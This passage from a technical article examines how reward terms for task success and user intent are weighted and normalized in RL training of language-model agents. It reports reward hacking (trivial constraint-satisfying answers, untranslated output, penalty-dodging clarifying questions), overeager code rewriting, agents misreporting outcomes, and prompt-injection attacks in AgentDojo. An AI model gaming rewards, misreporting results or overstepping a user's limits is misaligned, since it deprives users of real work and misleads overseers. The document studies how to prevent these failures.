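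The gate can also run the other way, so that the task term counts only if the intent grade reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6 and the grade rescaled from 0 to 1, the totals are 1.56 for B, 0.78 for C, 0.56 for D and 0.33 for A. This puts B first and C second, the order that was hard to get by choosing a weight. But a noisy judge can now remove the whole task reward by grading a borderline rollout 5.9 instead of 6.1. An agent that rarely reaches the threshold would also get too little reward for passing tests to learn to pass them.

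Verma describes that last difficulty for an agent that fills in web forms. Rewarding each step separately taught the agent to keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Rewarding only runs that ended in a submitted form removed nearly all of the signal early on, when almost every run failed. Verma therefore sorts the terms before gating any of them. Penalties for unsafe actions, invalid tool calls and loops always apply. Credit for progress depends on checking the state of the page, so a click that doesn't change the page earns no credit. Only extras such as efficiency are gated on success or verified progress.

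By that logic, breaking a user's explicit prohibition should count on every run, as unsafe actions do, while a preference about style could reasonably count only once the code works.

### Targets instead of weights

With a constraint, the developer states how often a behaviour may occur, and the training procedure finds the weight. Girgis and colleagues build this into GRPO using Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimizing one quantity while keeping others within limits. One term is the main reward. Each constraint k has a cost of 1 if the rollout violates it and 0 otherwise, and a permitted violation rate dₖ. If Jₖ is the current violation rate, the basic update to the constraint's multiplier λₖ is

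λₖ ← λₖ + η (Jₖ − dₖ)

where η is a small step size and λₖ can't fall below zero. If the agent may change the public interface in 1% of runs but does so in 5%, the multiplier rises at each step until violations fall. If the rate drops below 1%, the multiplier shrinks and the main reward regains influence.

Girgis and colleagues also pass the multipliers through a softmax, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one, including a share for the main reward. This prevents any multiplier from growing without limit, but strengthening one constraint weakens every other term. The method normalizes each term separately and weights it by its current share, so the advantage is the main reward's share times its standardized score, minus each constraint's share times its standardized cost.

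They first tried it on a simulated 10-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava, which covers a fifth of the squares, and keeping its battery from falling below 10%. They allowed a violation rate of 1% for each hazard and trained five seeds for 512,000 episodes. With per-term normalization, the agent's violation rates rose toward 1%, which let it reach the goal more reliably. With joint normalization, the agent avoided both hazards almost completely from early in training, even though the multipliers were small. Training was also less stable.

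Fixed weights showed the same difference. Under joint normalization, a lava weight of only 0.01 reduced contact with lava to about its lowest level, while under per-term normalization contact fell gradually as the weight rose. When every attempt in a group reaches the goal, or none does, the lava penalty may be the only term that varies. Joint normalization then cancels its weight, which would explain the difference.

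Avoiding lava completely is a fault only under some constraints. Girgis and colleagues want the agent to use its allowance, because caution reduces its progress. A developer who permits 1% of runs to break a user's limits probably sees 1% as a ceiling and would be happy with zero. The method, however, treats any unused allowance as room for more of the main reward.

### Weights, products and targets in a driving test

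The driving experiment compares more of the options. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan the next four seconds of a car's path. The benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, averages softer scores such as progress and comfort, then multiplies that average by four pass-or-fail checks: no collision at fault, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and obeying traffic lights. One failed check therefore makes the score zero.

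They tried using that product directly as the reward. They also tried fixed weights, including a set that gave the drivable area a weight of 0.8 because the model was weakest there. For the constrained runs, they required each of three checks to pass 99% of the time and left out traffic lights, which the model almost always obeyed.

| Training | Score, real scenes | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Score, synthetic scenes |
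|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the product | 0.612 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.381 |
| 0.8 on drivable area, joint | 0.463 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.350 |
| 0.8 on drivable area, per-term | 0.623 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.385 |
| Targets, joint | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.436 |
| Targets, per-term | 0.774 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.516 |
| Targets, PPO | 0.737 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.536 |

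Training on the benchmark's own score made that score worse. PPO on the same product also scored below the starting model on real scenes, at 0.589, so the problem isn't specific to GRPO. A product acts as a gate because any term that is zero makes the whole reward zero. If every planned path in a group fails at least one check, they all score zero and the model can't learn which was closest to acceptable. Girgis and colleagues attribute the worse scores to this loss of signal.

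Multiplying rewards sometimes works better than adding them. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, used the product of format and correctness rewards as a baseline on science questions. Compared with a sum, the product raised a DeepSeek model's overall score from 41.4 to 44.4 but lowered a small Qwen model's from 63.2 to 54.3. In their tool-calling test, it raised correct formatting from 64.4% to 88.2% and left the benchmark's accuracy measure about the same. Loss of signal can't explain why the two science results differ, because before training the DeepSeek model never gave a correct answer in the right format on either test, while the small Qwen model sometimes did.

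With fixed weights under joint normalization, the model left the road more often than before training, even though the drivable-area term had sixteen times the weight of the main reward. Similarly, in the constrained run under joint normalization, the model never reached the 99% target during training, although the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the main reward's share fell almost to zero. The model's progress score also kept rising long after progress should have stopped mattering.

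Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the shared divisor, which lets terms with a large spread dominate. For example, suppose that every path in a group stays on the road and passes the other checks, so only the main reward, which has a share of 0.01, varies. Joint normalization cancels the 0.01, and training pushes the model at full strength to drive further and faster. Per-term normalization keeps the share, so those advantages are a hundredth of the size. The model already stayed on the drivable area in 79% of real test scenes before this training, so such groups were probably common.

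With per-term normalization, the multipliers worked as intended. Compliance with the drivable area improved within about 1,000 steps while progress fell. At around step 2,500 the model began to cause more collisions, and the collision multiplier rose sharply in response, which a fixed weight could not have done.

Targets helped more than the choice of normalization. Even the jointly normalized run with targets beat every run with fixed weights, by at least 0.12 on real scenes. PPO with targets, which doesn't normalize within groups, did best on the synthetic scenes. But each run took nearly 20 hours on eight GPUs, and Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, so a longer search might have found better ones.

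### A target for correctness

In their third experiment, Girgis and colleagues made correctness a constraint and brevity the main reward. This reflects a common goal of making answers as short as possible without letting accuracy fall below some level. They trained three Qwen models on GSM8K and required the correct format and a whole-number answer 99% of the time.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Average length, 7B |
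|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| Targets, joint | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 tokens |
| Targets, per-term | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 tokens |
| Targets, PPO | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 tokens |

At 7B, GDPO's answers were half as long as the constrained method's, but scored 12 points lower on correctness. The target prevented that trade-off. A lower length weight might also have prevented it, but the comparison doesn't include a sweep of GDPO's weights. It also omits the untrained models, so it can't show whether any method made them better at maths. PPO reached slightly higher correctness at 7B but did worse at the smaller sizes, and it needs a second network.

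The developer now sets targets instead of weights. Targets are easier to explain, because a person who has never seen the training code can understand "at least 95% correct." But Girgis and colleagues had to set a different correctness target for each model size (75%, 90% and 95%), because a small model can't reach a large model's target. The models met these targets on the training problems but fell 4 to 10 points short on the test, so a developer needs to leave some margin.

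If a constraint's target is impossible to meet, its multiplier keeps rising. Because the shares add up to one, this reduces the influence of every other term and can ruin the run. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on the other constraints could stop completely, and suggest tightening targets gradually during training. Someone also has to decide what counts as a violation, since trivial and serious violations are treated the same unless they are separate constraints.

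### Weights that follow the statistics

Other methods adjust the weights without a target. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites six from 2026, which respond to variance within groups, training progress or conflicts between rewards. One of them, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, shrinks a term's weight as the model nears the maximum score on it. The developer still has to set the initial weights.

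*SAW* (2026) bases each reward term's weight on its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The weights can be applied to the raw rewards before joint normalization or to the standardized scores in GDPO. For a term scored 0 or 1 with success rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It is 3 at a success rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%, so weights proportional to it shift training toward the terms the model still fails most often.

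Unlike the standardized scores it multiplies, this coefficient depends on where the scale's zero is. If a lenient judge adds 3 points to every grade, the coefficient falls and the judge's term loses weight. If a reward runs from −3 to 3, its mean can be close to zero, which makes the coefficient very large. A developer would have to shift such terms to a positive scale first, and the size of the shift would then affect the weights.

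Zhai and colleagues tested SAW on top of GDPO by training models to write database queries. Adding SAW lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The standard deviations across seeds were between 0.3 and 1.7 points, so SAW had no clear effect.

*SAW* also compares its method with one from 2025 that computes a separate gradient for each term at every step and raises the weights of terms whose gradients point the same way as the overall update. This reduces conflict, but it could do so by favoring the direction most terms share. If an intent term's gradient opposes those of two task terms that point the same way, the rule would tend to lower the weight on intent.

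Adaptive rules measure how much a term varies, how close it is to its maximum or how well it agrees with the others. None of these shows how important the term is. If a model usually stays within its users' limits but often misplaces a formatting tag, the rule would put more weight on the tag. Developers who use such a rule should set a minimum weight for any term that must not be neglected.

### Sending each term to the tokens it concerns

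Zhai and colleagues propose MRTPO, which changes which tokens a reward term affects, whereas the methods described so far change how much the term counts for the response as a whole. In ordinary GRPO and in GDPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a database query uses the wrong column but is otherwise well written, the reward for good format can outweigh the penalty for the wrong result, and the update then reinforces the wrong column too.

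MRTPO finds the relevant tokens by comparing the model's predictions when it is given different information. For each reward, the developer writes down what the verifier checks against, such as the required format, the database's error message or the correct query. Then, for each reward, the training code runs the finished response through the model twice, once with all of this information in the prompt and once without that reward's information. At each token, it measures how far apart the model's two sets of next-token probabilities are. A large distance means that the information is relevant to that token.

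Let q be this distance for a token and q̄ its average over the response. The token's share of that reward's advantage is

(1 − β) + β q / q̄

with β set to 0.5. A token with four times the average distance gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and a token with no distance gets half. The shares average to one, so the reward's total influence on the response doesn't change.

On the database queries, MRTPO raised average accuracy over GDPO from 67.3% to 68.6% for the smaller model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for the larger. The gain depended on which tokens got which shares. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the shares within each response, the larger model's accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO's. In tool calling, MRTPO's final scores were close to GDPO's, but after ten training steps the smaller model used the required format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO, compared with 2% with GDPO.

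The instruction-following test is closer to the problem of user intent. Each prompt had between five and thirteen requirements that a program could check, and each requirement was its own reward. Here the training code needs no extra information, because it can delete one requirement from the prompt and check which predictions change. On IFBench, which tests kinds of requirement the models hadn't trained on, MRTPO beat GDPO by 2.4 points for one model and 3.2 for the other. On another test, it raised one model's score by 2.5 points and lowered the other's by 1.8. When a response satisfied a request to end with a given phrase, about 40% of the distance fell on that phrase, which made up about 4% of the tokens.

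For the coding agent, deleting "don't change the public interface" from the prompt should alter the model's predictions most where it decides whether to rename a function. The penalty would then fall mainly on the renaming and have little effect on the rest of the fix. Zhai and colleagues haven't tested this on long agent runs, or with a judge model as the scorer. A length penalty can't be traced to particular tokens, so it stays spread evenly over all of them.

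The extra passes made each training step 10% to 20% longer. The developer still has to choose the weights, since Zhai and colleagues set all of them to 1.

### Training a policy for each reward

Liang and colleagues go further and avoid combining the rewards into one advantage. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate policy for each reward, plus one negative policy that learns what responses look like when they fail on any of them. To choose the next token, it combines the policies' logits, the raw scores that each assigns to the possible tokens:

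z = Σₖ αₖ zₖ − γ z₋

where zₖ comes from the policy for reward k, z₋ comes from the negative policy, and the weights αₖ add up to 1 + γ. The developer can change these weights after training, without training again.

The policies share one language model, because separate models would take too much memory. Each policy has its own short learned prefix, which determines which policy the model acts as. PRISM removes the conflict between rewards from the advantage but only reduces it in the parameters. Every positive policy also updates the shared model, so conflicting rewards can still pull its parameters in different directions.

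On science questions, PRISM had the best overall score for all three models that Liang and colleagues trained, with reported leads over the best baseline of 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points. The largest lead comes mostly from formatting. On the harder of the two tests, 81% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 28% for the best baseline, while accuracy was 33% compared with 31%. The lead of 8.0 points appears to contain an arithmetic error. The table gives one component as 58.45, but it should be the average of 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which is 47.6. With the correct average, the lead is about 2.6 points.

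Other results were closer. In tool calling, PRISM's overall accuracy was 53.5% against GDPO's 52.1% on one measure, and 36.2% against 36.4% on another. On general instructions scored separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, PRISM raised the average of the two scores from 3.26 to 3.41. The tables don't report the spread between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

PRISM's main drawback is that, even after training, it has to run several policies for every token it generates (four if there are three rewards). They run in parallel, so the user doesn't wait four times as long, but memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of policies. A developer who needs only one setting of the weights would use this extra memory and computation on every request without benefiting from the flexibility.

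Liang and colleagues tested that flexibility by giving one of three rewards a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 each. Each behaviour was strongest when its own reward had the largest weight. A developer could therefore give more weight to the user's limits when the agent works on a widely used library, and to passing tests when it works on a private script. The weights still have no natural unit, so a developer can't tell from a weight of 0.55 on a policy how many violations it will prevent. But trying another value requires an evaluation instead of a training run.

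## User intent against task completion

The weight on the intent term is easier to discuss as an exchange rate, which is how many more intent points a rollout that fails the tests needs from the judge to get the same advantage as one that passes. At a rate of 4, a failed attempt graded 8 gets the same advantage as a working fix graded 4. People who use the coding agent can say whether that trade-off seems right, which they could hardly do for an intent weight of 0.3.

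### The rate under each normalization

Every option multiplies a raw score's distance from the group mean by a coefficient. The exchange rate is the coefficient for passing the tests divided by the coefficient for one intent point. Joint normalization divides both coefficients by the standard deviation of the sum, which cancels, and mean-only normalization doesn't divide at all. Both give a rate of w_T / w_I, where w_T is the weight on the tests and w_I is the weight on one intent point. Per-term normalization divides the two coefficients by different standard deviations, so the rate becomes

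(w_T / w_I) × sd(intent) / sd(tests)

GDPO's batch step and CorrGRPO's divisor do not change the rate. The table gives the rate for the four rollouts in the running example with equal nominal weights, in points on the original 1-to-10 scale.

| Option | Raw grade | Grade rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization | 1 | 9 |
| Mean-only normalization | 1 | 9 |
| Per-term normalization | 2.8 | 2.8 |

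Ranking B first and C second requires a rate between 2 and 4, which only per-term normalization gives here, and only by luck.

### How the rate drifts

Under joint and mean-only normalization, the exchange rate is the same in every group where both terms vary. Under per-term normalization, it changes with the pass rate. As the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%, the standard deviation of the test results falls from 0.50 to 0.22, which multiplies the task term's coefficient by about 2.3. If the spread of the intent grades stays at 1.41 points, the exchange rate rises from 2.8 to 6.5.

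The rise is smaller in groups of eight, where the test results have a standard deviation of at least 0.33 whenever they vary. Averaged over the groups with mixed results, the rate goes from 3.1 to 4.1. Even this smaller rise can reverse a ranking. Rollout C fails the tests but respects the request, and it scores four intent points higher than rollout A. C ranks higher in a group with four passes and four failures, where the rate is 2.8, but A ranks higher in a group with seven passes and one failure, where the rate is 4.3.

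The rate can also fall. If the standard deviation of the judge's grades shrinks to 0.3 points, the average rate at a 95% pass rate is 0.9, so a one-point difference in grade outweighs a failed test. As a model improves, its pass rate tends to rise and its grades tend to bunch together, so a developer can't easily predict which way the rate will move.

Meanwhile, more groups tie on the tests. At a 95% pass rate, all eight rollouts pass in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and only the intent term drives the update in those groups. Intent can therefore gain influence over the whole batch even as each passed test becomes worth more intent points in the mixed groups, where some rollouts pass and others fail.

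To see the size of this effect, suppose the two terms are equally weighted and uncorrelated, and the developer has rescaled the grades to 0–1 with their spread fixed at 1.41 original points. Each term's share of the batch's squared advantages roughly measures how much it contributes.

| Option | Exchange rate, 50% pass | Exchange rate, 95% pass | Intent's share, 50% pass | Intent's share, 95% pass |
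|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint normalization | 9 | 9 | 11% | 72% |
| Mean-only normalization | 9 | 9 | 10% | 37% |
| Per-term normalization | 3.1 | 4.1 | 50% | 75% |

Joint normalization is the most misleading because its exchange rate is constant and heavily favours the tests, yet intent's share of the total rises from about a ninth to nearly three quarters. The share changes less under mean-only normalization because the groups that tie on the tests have small advantages.

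The configuration file contains the weights, the name of the normalization option and the group size, but not the standard deviations or pass rates. Those come from the rollouts, which change with every update. The exchange rate between user intent and task completion can therefore differ between two runs with identical files if they start from different models or use different prompts.

The rule for discarding groups also affects which reward terms can produce an update. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model to classify the risks in agents' behaviour, keeps any group that varies in at least one of its three terms, so variation in a single term is enough. A developer who instead discards groups whose responses all get the same test result would lose about two thirds of groups at a 95% pass rate, including every group that varies only in intent.

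### When the user's wishes crowd out the task

In translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues, the style reward outweighed the task reward, although one might expect the task to dominate when the weights are wrong because tests give clear and widely spread scores. The prompts asked for an easy-to-read translation. One reward scored accuracy against a reference translation (the task), and the other scored readability (the style the user wanted). The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, then had GPT-4o-mini compare its translations with the untrained model's.

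| Training | Not in Chinese | Not in Chinese, with language penalty | Win rate against untrained model | Win rate, with language penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7% | 14.7% | 50% | 50% |
| Joint normalization | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| Mean-only normalization | 70.7% | 1.2% | 28.3% | 69.6% |
| Per-term normalization | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

Joint normalization produced a model that usually didn't translate into Chinese. An example from the English-to-Japanese version suggests how skipping the translation could earn a higher reward. A response in plain English scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 and 0.69. With equal weights, the totals are 1.56 and 1.09. Accuracy would need about five times the weight of readability for the Japanese version to score higher.

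The accuracy score in that example was also faulty, because it gave an untranslated text only 0.12 less than a translation. Normalization can enlarge such a small difference, but a direct penalty addresses the fault. Ichihara and colleagues tested one by giving any output in the wrong language a very bad readability score. The readability term still dominated, but it now pushed the model to write in Chinese, and joint normalization's win rate rose to within 2.5 points of per-term normalization's.

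Larger groups made the Japanese results worse under joint normalization. The Japanese model Sarashina scored 0.77 for readability and 0.67 for accuracy with two samples per prompt, and 0.87 and 0.64 with six. Per-term normalization gave nearly the same scores at every group size.

Similarly, a model can follow explicit instructions at the expense of the task. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) separates what the user wants to know from the constraints on the answer, such as a required number of words. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers and answered only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". A program that checks only the constraint would give this full marks. Judge models gave it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for DeepSeek's answer to the same question without the constraint.

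Across five model configurations, training with the share of constraints satisfied as the reward raised success on a benchmark of such constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so the difficulty of meeting harder constraints doesn't fully explain the decline.

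The researchers' remedy, CALIF, adds a substitute for the missing task term. It measures how probable the response is, according to a frozen copy of the starting model, when that copy sees the question without the constraints. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without, and the average log-probabilities of those answers set a lower and an upper bound. During training, the reward depends on where a response falls:

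- Below the lower bound, it gets only the constraint reward.
- Between the bounds, it gets a further 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint.
- Above the upper bound, it gets zero.

The upper bound is there because probable text isn't always good. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability directly, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote repetitive answers more than three times as long as before, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With both bounds, CALIF averaged 34.6% success on the constraints and 4.59 for quality across the five configurations. It kept a little under half of the gain on constraints without making the answers worse.

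Varying the bonus from 0.001 to 1.0 also made surprisingly little difference. At every value Yoon and colleagues tried, the model met more constraints than before training and its answers stayed about as good. Part of the reason could be that when all eight responses to a prompt meet the same share of the constraints, only the bonus varies, and joint normalization removes its coefficient. The researchers don't test this explanation.

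The choice of normalization seems to matter less when all the reward terms are of the same kind. In the instruction-following test by Zhai and colleagues, each requirement was its own reward. Joint normalization averaged 61.1% and GDPO 61.4% for one model, and 56.5% and 56.7% for the other. These differences are well within the variation between seeds. But neither method had a reward term for the overall quality of the answer.

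A penalty for breaking the user's limits can make doing nothing the highest-scoring choice. The coding company Cursor trained its Composer model with a penalty for unwanted edits. According to AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026), the model learned to avoid the penalty by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate dropped steeply.

Simple arithmetic explains why this can happen. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns g, an unwanted edit costs c, and a question earns nothing. If the user keeps an edit with probability q, asking has the higher expected reward whenever

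q · g < (1 − q) · c

When the penalty equals the credit, the model gets more reward on average by asking about any edit that has less than a 50% chance of being kept. If the penalty is four times the credit, that threshold rises to 80%. A developer who raises the penalty to protect users therefore also makes the model ask more often instead of making the edit.

### Resisting instructions from someone else

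An agent should also act only for its user. Hu and colleagues trained three Qwen models in AgentDojo, an environment where an attacker can plant instructions in the text that tools return. One reward was 1 if the agent completed the user's task despite the attack, and the other was 1 if the attack failed. With equal weights, completing the task counts as much as resisting the attack, so an agent that does nothing earns as much as one that completes the task and also obeys the attacker.

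The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results in AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which Hu and colleagues used only for testing.

| Measure | Untrained | Joint normalization | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 38.1% | 90.5% | 85.7% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 30.5% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 11.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
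| Agent Security Bench: tasks completed without an attack | 64.8% | 30.0% | 59.8% |
| Agent Security Bench: tasks completed under attack | 47.0% | 41.8% | 53.3% |

In the training environment, joint normalization improved both behaviours. On the other benchmark, the same model completed fewer than half as many tasks as before without an attack. Hu and colleagues note that avoiding tools can prevent both an attack and the completion of the user's task. Perhaps the model had learned to avoid unfamiliar tools. But of the other two models, the 3-billion-parameter one raised its completion rate without an attack from 10.0% to 21.8%, and the 8-billion-parameter one stayed at 60.0%.

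The exchange rate is the same for both methods, so the 30-point gap between them must come from the size of the updates or from chance differences between runs. A sensible exchange rate therefore doesn't ensure that a balance learned in one environment carries over to another.

### When the task crowds out the user's wishes

The more familiar failure is an agent that does too much to finish its task. OpenAI found "overeagerness to complete the task" in GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a June 2026 system card quoted in *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026). Experiments on code repair show that rewarding only task success can encourage this behavior. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a model trained only on correctness fixed more and more bugs, but it also rewrote more of the code each time, and its edit cost eventually passed 0.6. *PreciseCoder* (2026) reports the same pattern with unit tests as the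 reward, and its model also increasingly "fixed" code that had no bugs.

The closest experiment to the running example is in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025). Sun, Zhou and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model to satisfy a user as well as complete a task. The tasks were finding the functions that a software repair would have to change and answering research questions by searching documents. A simulated user made a vague request and had a preference about how the agent should ask for details. The reward for GRPO was the sum of a task score of up to 1, a term for how much effort the questions required from the user, and a term for following the preference.

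Their coefficients determine how much task success counts relative to the user's preferences about questions. The reward falls by 0.1 for a long question if the user prefers short ones, by 0.5 for an open question if the user answers only multiple-choice questions, and by 1 for asking anything if the user wants no questions. One full task success therefore offsets ten violations of the first kind, two of the second or one of the third. A question that the user can answer only by doing further work lowers the reward by another 0.5.

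However, the rate doesn't apply to every run, because the training code limits the total reward to between 0 and 1. An agent that fails completely gets zero whether it ignored the user's preference once or five times. In a failed run, considerate behaviour earns only a bonus of 0.05 for each of the two user terms. The preference term therefore mainly affects runs that earned some task credit.

The table shows the results on the software task, out of 100.

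| Reward | Task score | Low-effort questions | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and question effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Task and preference | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training on the task alone made the agent worse at following preferences, including on the research questions, where its preference score fell from 64.8 to 48.2. Adherence to one preference, for questions in JSON, fell from about 100% to 30% when the reward left out preferences. Adding both user terms, one for preferences and one for low-effort questions, lowered the score on the software task by only half a point. The two user terms conflicted more sharply with each other, since rewarding low-effort questions without rewarding preferences gave the lowest preference score in the table.

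These results are encouraging, but the preference scores before and after training cover different sets of runs. The score includes only runs in which the agent asked at least one question, and training on all three rewards raised the share of vague software requests that led to a question from about 50% to 100%. Sun and colleagues also don't vary the penalties for breaking a preference. Their preliminary test only compared training with no question penalties or bonuses, with penalties alone, and with both, so it is unclear whether a penalty of 0.2 would have worked as well as 0.5.

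Tests with real people are rare in this area, but here thirty-three participants with programming experience worked on software problems with three anonymous agents. They gave the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. Some still complained that the trained agent made fixes more elaborate than necessary. Training rewarded it for asking questions in the way a user likes, but the reward had no term for keeping its changes small.

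Other recipes limit the work itself. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the specification lists behaviour that must not change, and the agent gets partial credit for each requirement it meets. Breaking any of the protected behaviour sets the whole reward to zero. *TRIP-Bench* (2026) scores each of the user's constraints as 0 or 1 at every turn of a conversation and normalizes the constraints separately, with a gate for basic feasibility. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent was rewarded for not undoing them.

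A better measure of user intent can make the relative weight of intent and task completion matter less. Smaller edits usually contain fewer unwanted changes, but some bugs need a large edit, so penalizing edit size also prevents some successful repairs. *PreciseCoder* instead rewards a model for making the edits that the repair needs and leaving out the others. Across three Qwen models, this reduced the average edit from 7–15 lines to 3, while the pass rate stayed about as high as with a reward for unit tests alone.

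Respecting a user's limit can even help with the task. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave leading models 400 short programs with small bugs. Adding "keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut unnecessary editing by about a third and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. On problems like these, intent and task terms would tend to rise together, so the exchange rate between them would affect fewer rankings.

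### Few experiments measure intent

Very few training experiments directly measure whether a model did what the user asked, within the limits the user set. Most studies of normalization, including the GDPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, combine correctness with terms such as length or format. These terms are convenient because a program can score them exactly, but they are weak measures of whether the model followed the user's intent.

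Length terms apply nearly the same rule to every prompt, so a model can learn to stay under 4,000 tokens once and apply that habit everywhere. A user's limits differ with each request, so the intent term may keep varying long after a length term has become almost constant. The judge that scores intent also makes errors that a token counter doesn't. Violating a user's limits even once, such as by deleting a file, may do far more harm than going one token over a length limit. Results on length therefore show how the arithmetic works in practice, but a developer can't infer from them which weight or normalization will protect a user's limits.

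More direct measures exist, mainly in benchmarks. *Harness-IF* (2026) gives coding agents specific rules on matters such as code style, workflow and tool use, and scores each rule as passed, failed or not applicable from a record of the agent's actions. A developer who turned these scores into rewards would have to decide what reward to give for "not applicable". Counting it as a pass would reward an agent for avoiding situations where the rule applies, much as Composer avoided edits.

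Tests can fail to match the request too. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, and that unit tests cover a small part of it. The team built a judge to find software tasks whose tests don't match their written instructions. Compared with human labels, its best version judged this with 76% precision and 87% recall. Where the mismatch goes unnoticed, some recorded task failures are failures to meet a requirement the user never stated, so the exchange rate compares intent with something other than the task.

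User satisfaction ratings are an imperfect measure of intent because they also reflect task success and presentation. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) compares task completion with ratings from simulated users. Some completed tasks left these users dissatisfied, while some failed tasks seemed finished because the agent misreported the outcome. Training on those ratings could teach an agent to misreport.

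Users' later behavior is harder to fake. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that training on live use made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. But an edit may disappear because it was wrong or because the user didn't want it, so these figures don't separate task completion from user intent.

### Checks during training

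A developer can monitor the exchange rate using the same logs that help diagnose a weight sweep. Under per-term normalization, the terms' standard deviations and weights determine the rate in each mixed group. The median rate and its range are worth plotting every few hundred steps, along with the share of groups that tie on the tests. An average rate alone would miss these tied groups, where only the intent term distinguishes the responses.

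The developer should compute the correlation between each reward term and the final advantages within each group, after any filtering and rescaling over the batch. A negative correlation for the intent term means that the update works against the user's request.

Reporting this correlation separately for mixed groups and for groups that tie on the tests is helpful. With joint normalization and the assumptions behind the earlier table of shares, intent's average correlation with the advantage would rise from about 0.33 to 0.80 as the pass rate goes from 50% to 95%. In mixed groups, it would stay between about 0.3 and 0.43. Almost all of the increase in the average would come from the tied groups, where the correlation is 1 by construction.

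Neither log shows whether the rate is the one the developer wants. For that, the developer can write pairs of rollouts, ask people which should rank higher, and compare their answers with the training code's advantages. The failures described above suggest some useful pairs:

- a working fix that renames a public function, and an attempt that stops and explains why it can't fix the bug without renaming it
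- a small correct edit, and an unnecessary question
- a completed task that also obeyed an attacker, and a run that did nothing
- an honest report of failure, and a false report of success
- a full answer that misses one formatting rule, and an empty answer that follows them all

The human side of this check could follow Zhu and colleagues, who had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing where each came from. For each pair, the developers chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. The researchers' measure of excess editing matched the majority choice in 94.8% of the decided cases on the first question and 96.9% on the second. For an intent term, people would also have to compare successful and failed attempts, and they may agree less often.

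Under joint or mean-only normalization, the order of a pair depends only on the two total rewards, so the developer can check it before training starts. Under per-term normalization, it also depends on the other rollouts in the group. The developer should substitute each pair for two rollouts in several logged groups, and repeat the test with groups from later in the run. Scoring each pair several times would show whether noise in the judge's grades can reverse the order.

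When the wrong rollout has the higher advantage, the separate scores help the developer find the cause. If the judge's grades look sensible, the developer can change the weight or the normalization. If the judge prefers the rollout that ignored the user, a larger intent weight will make the problem worse.
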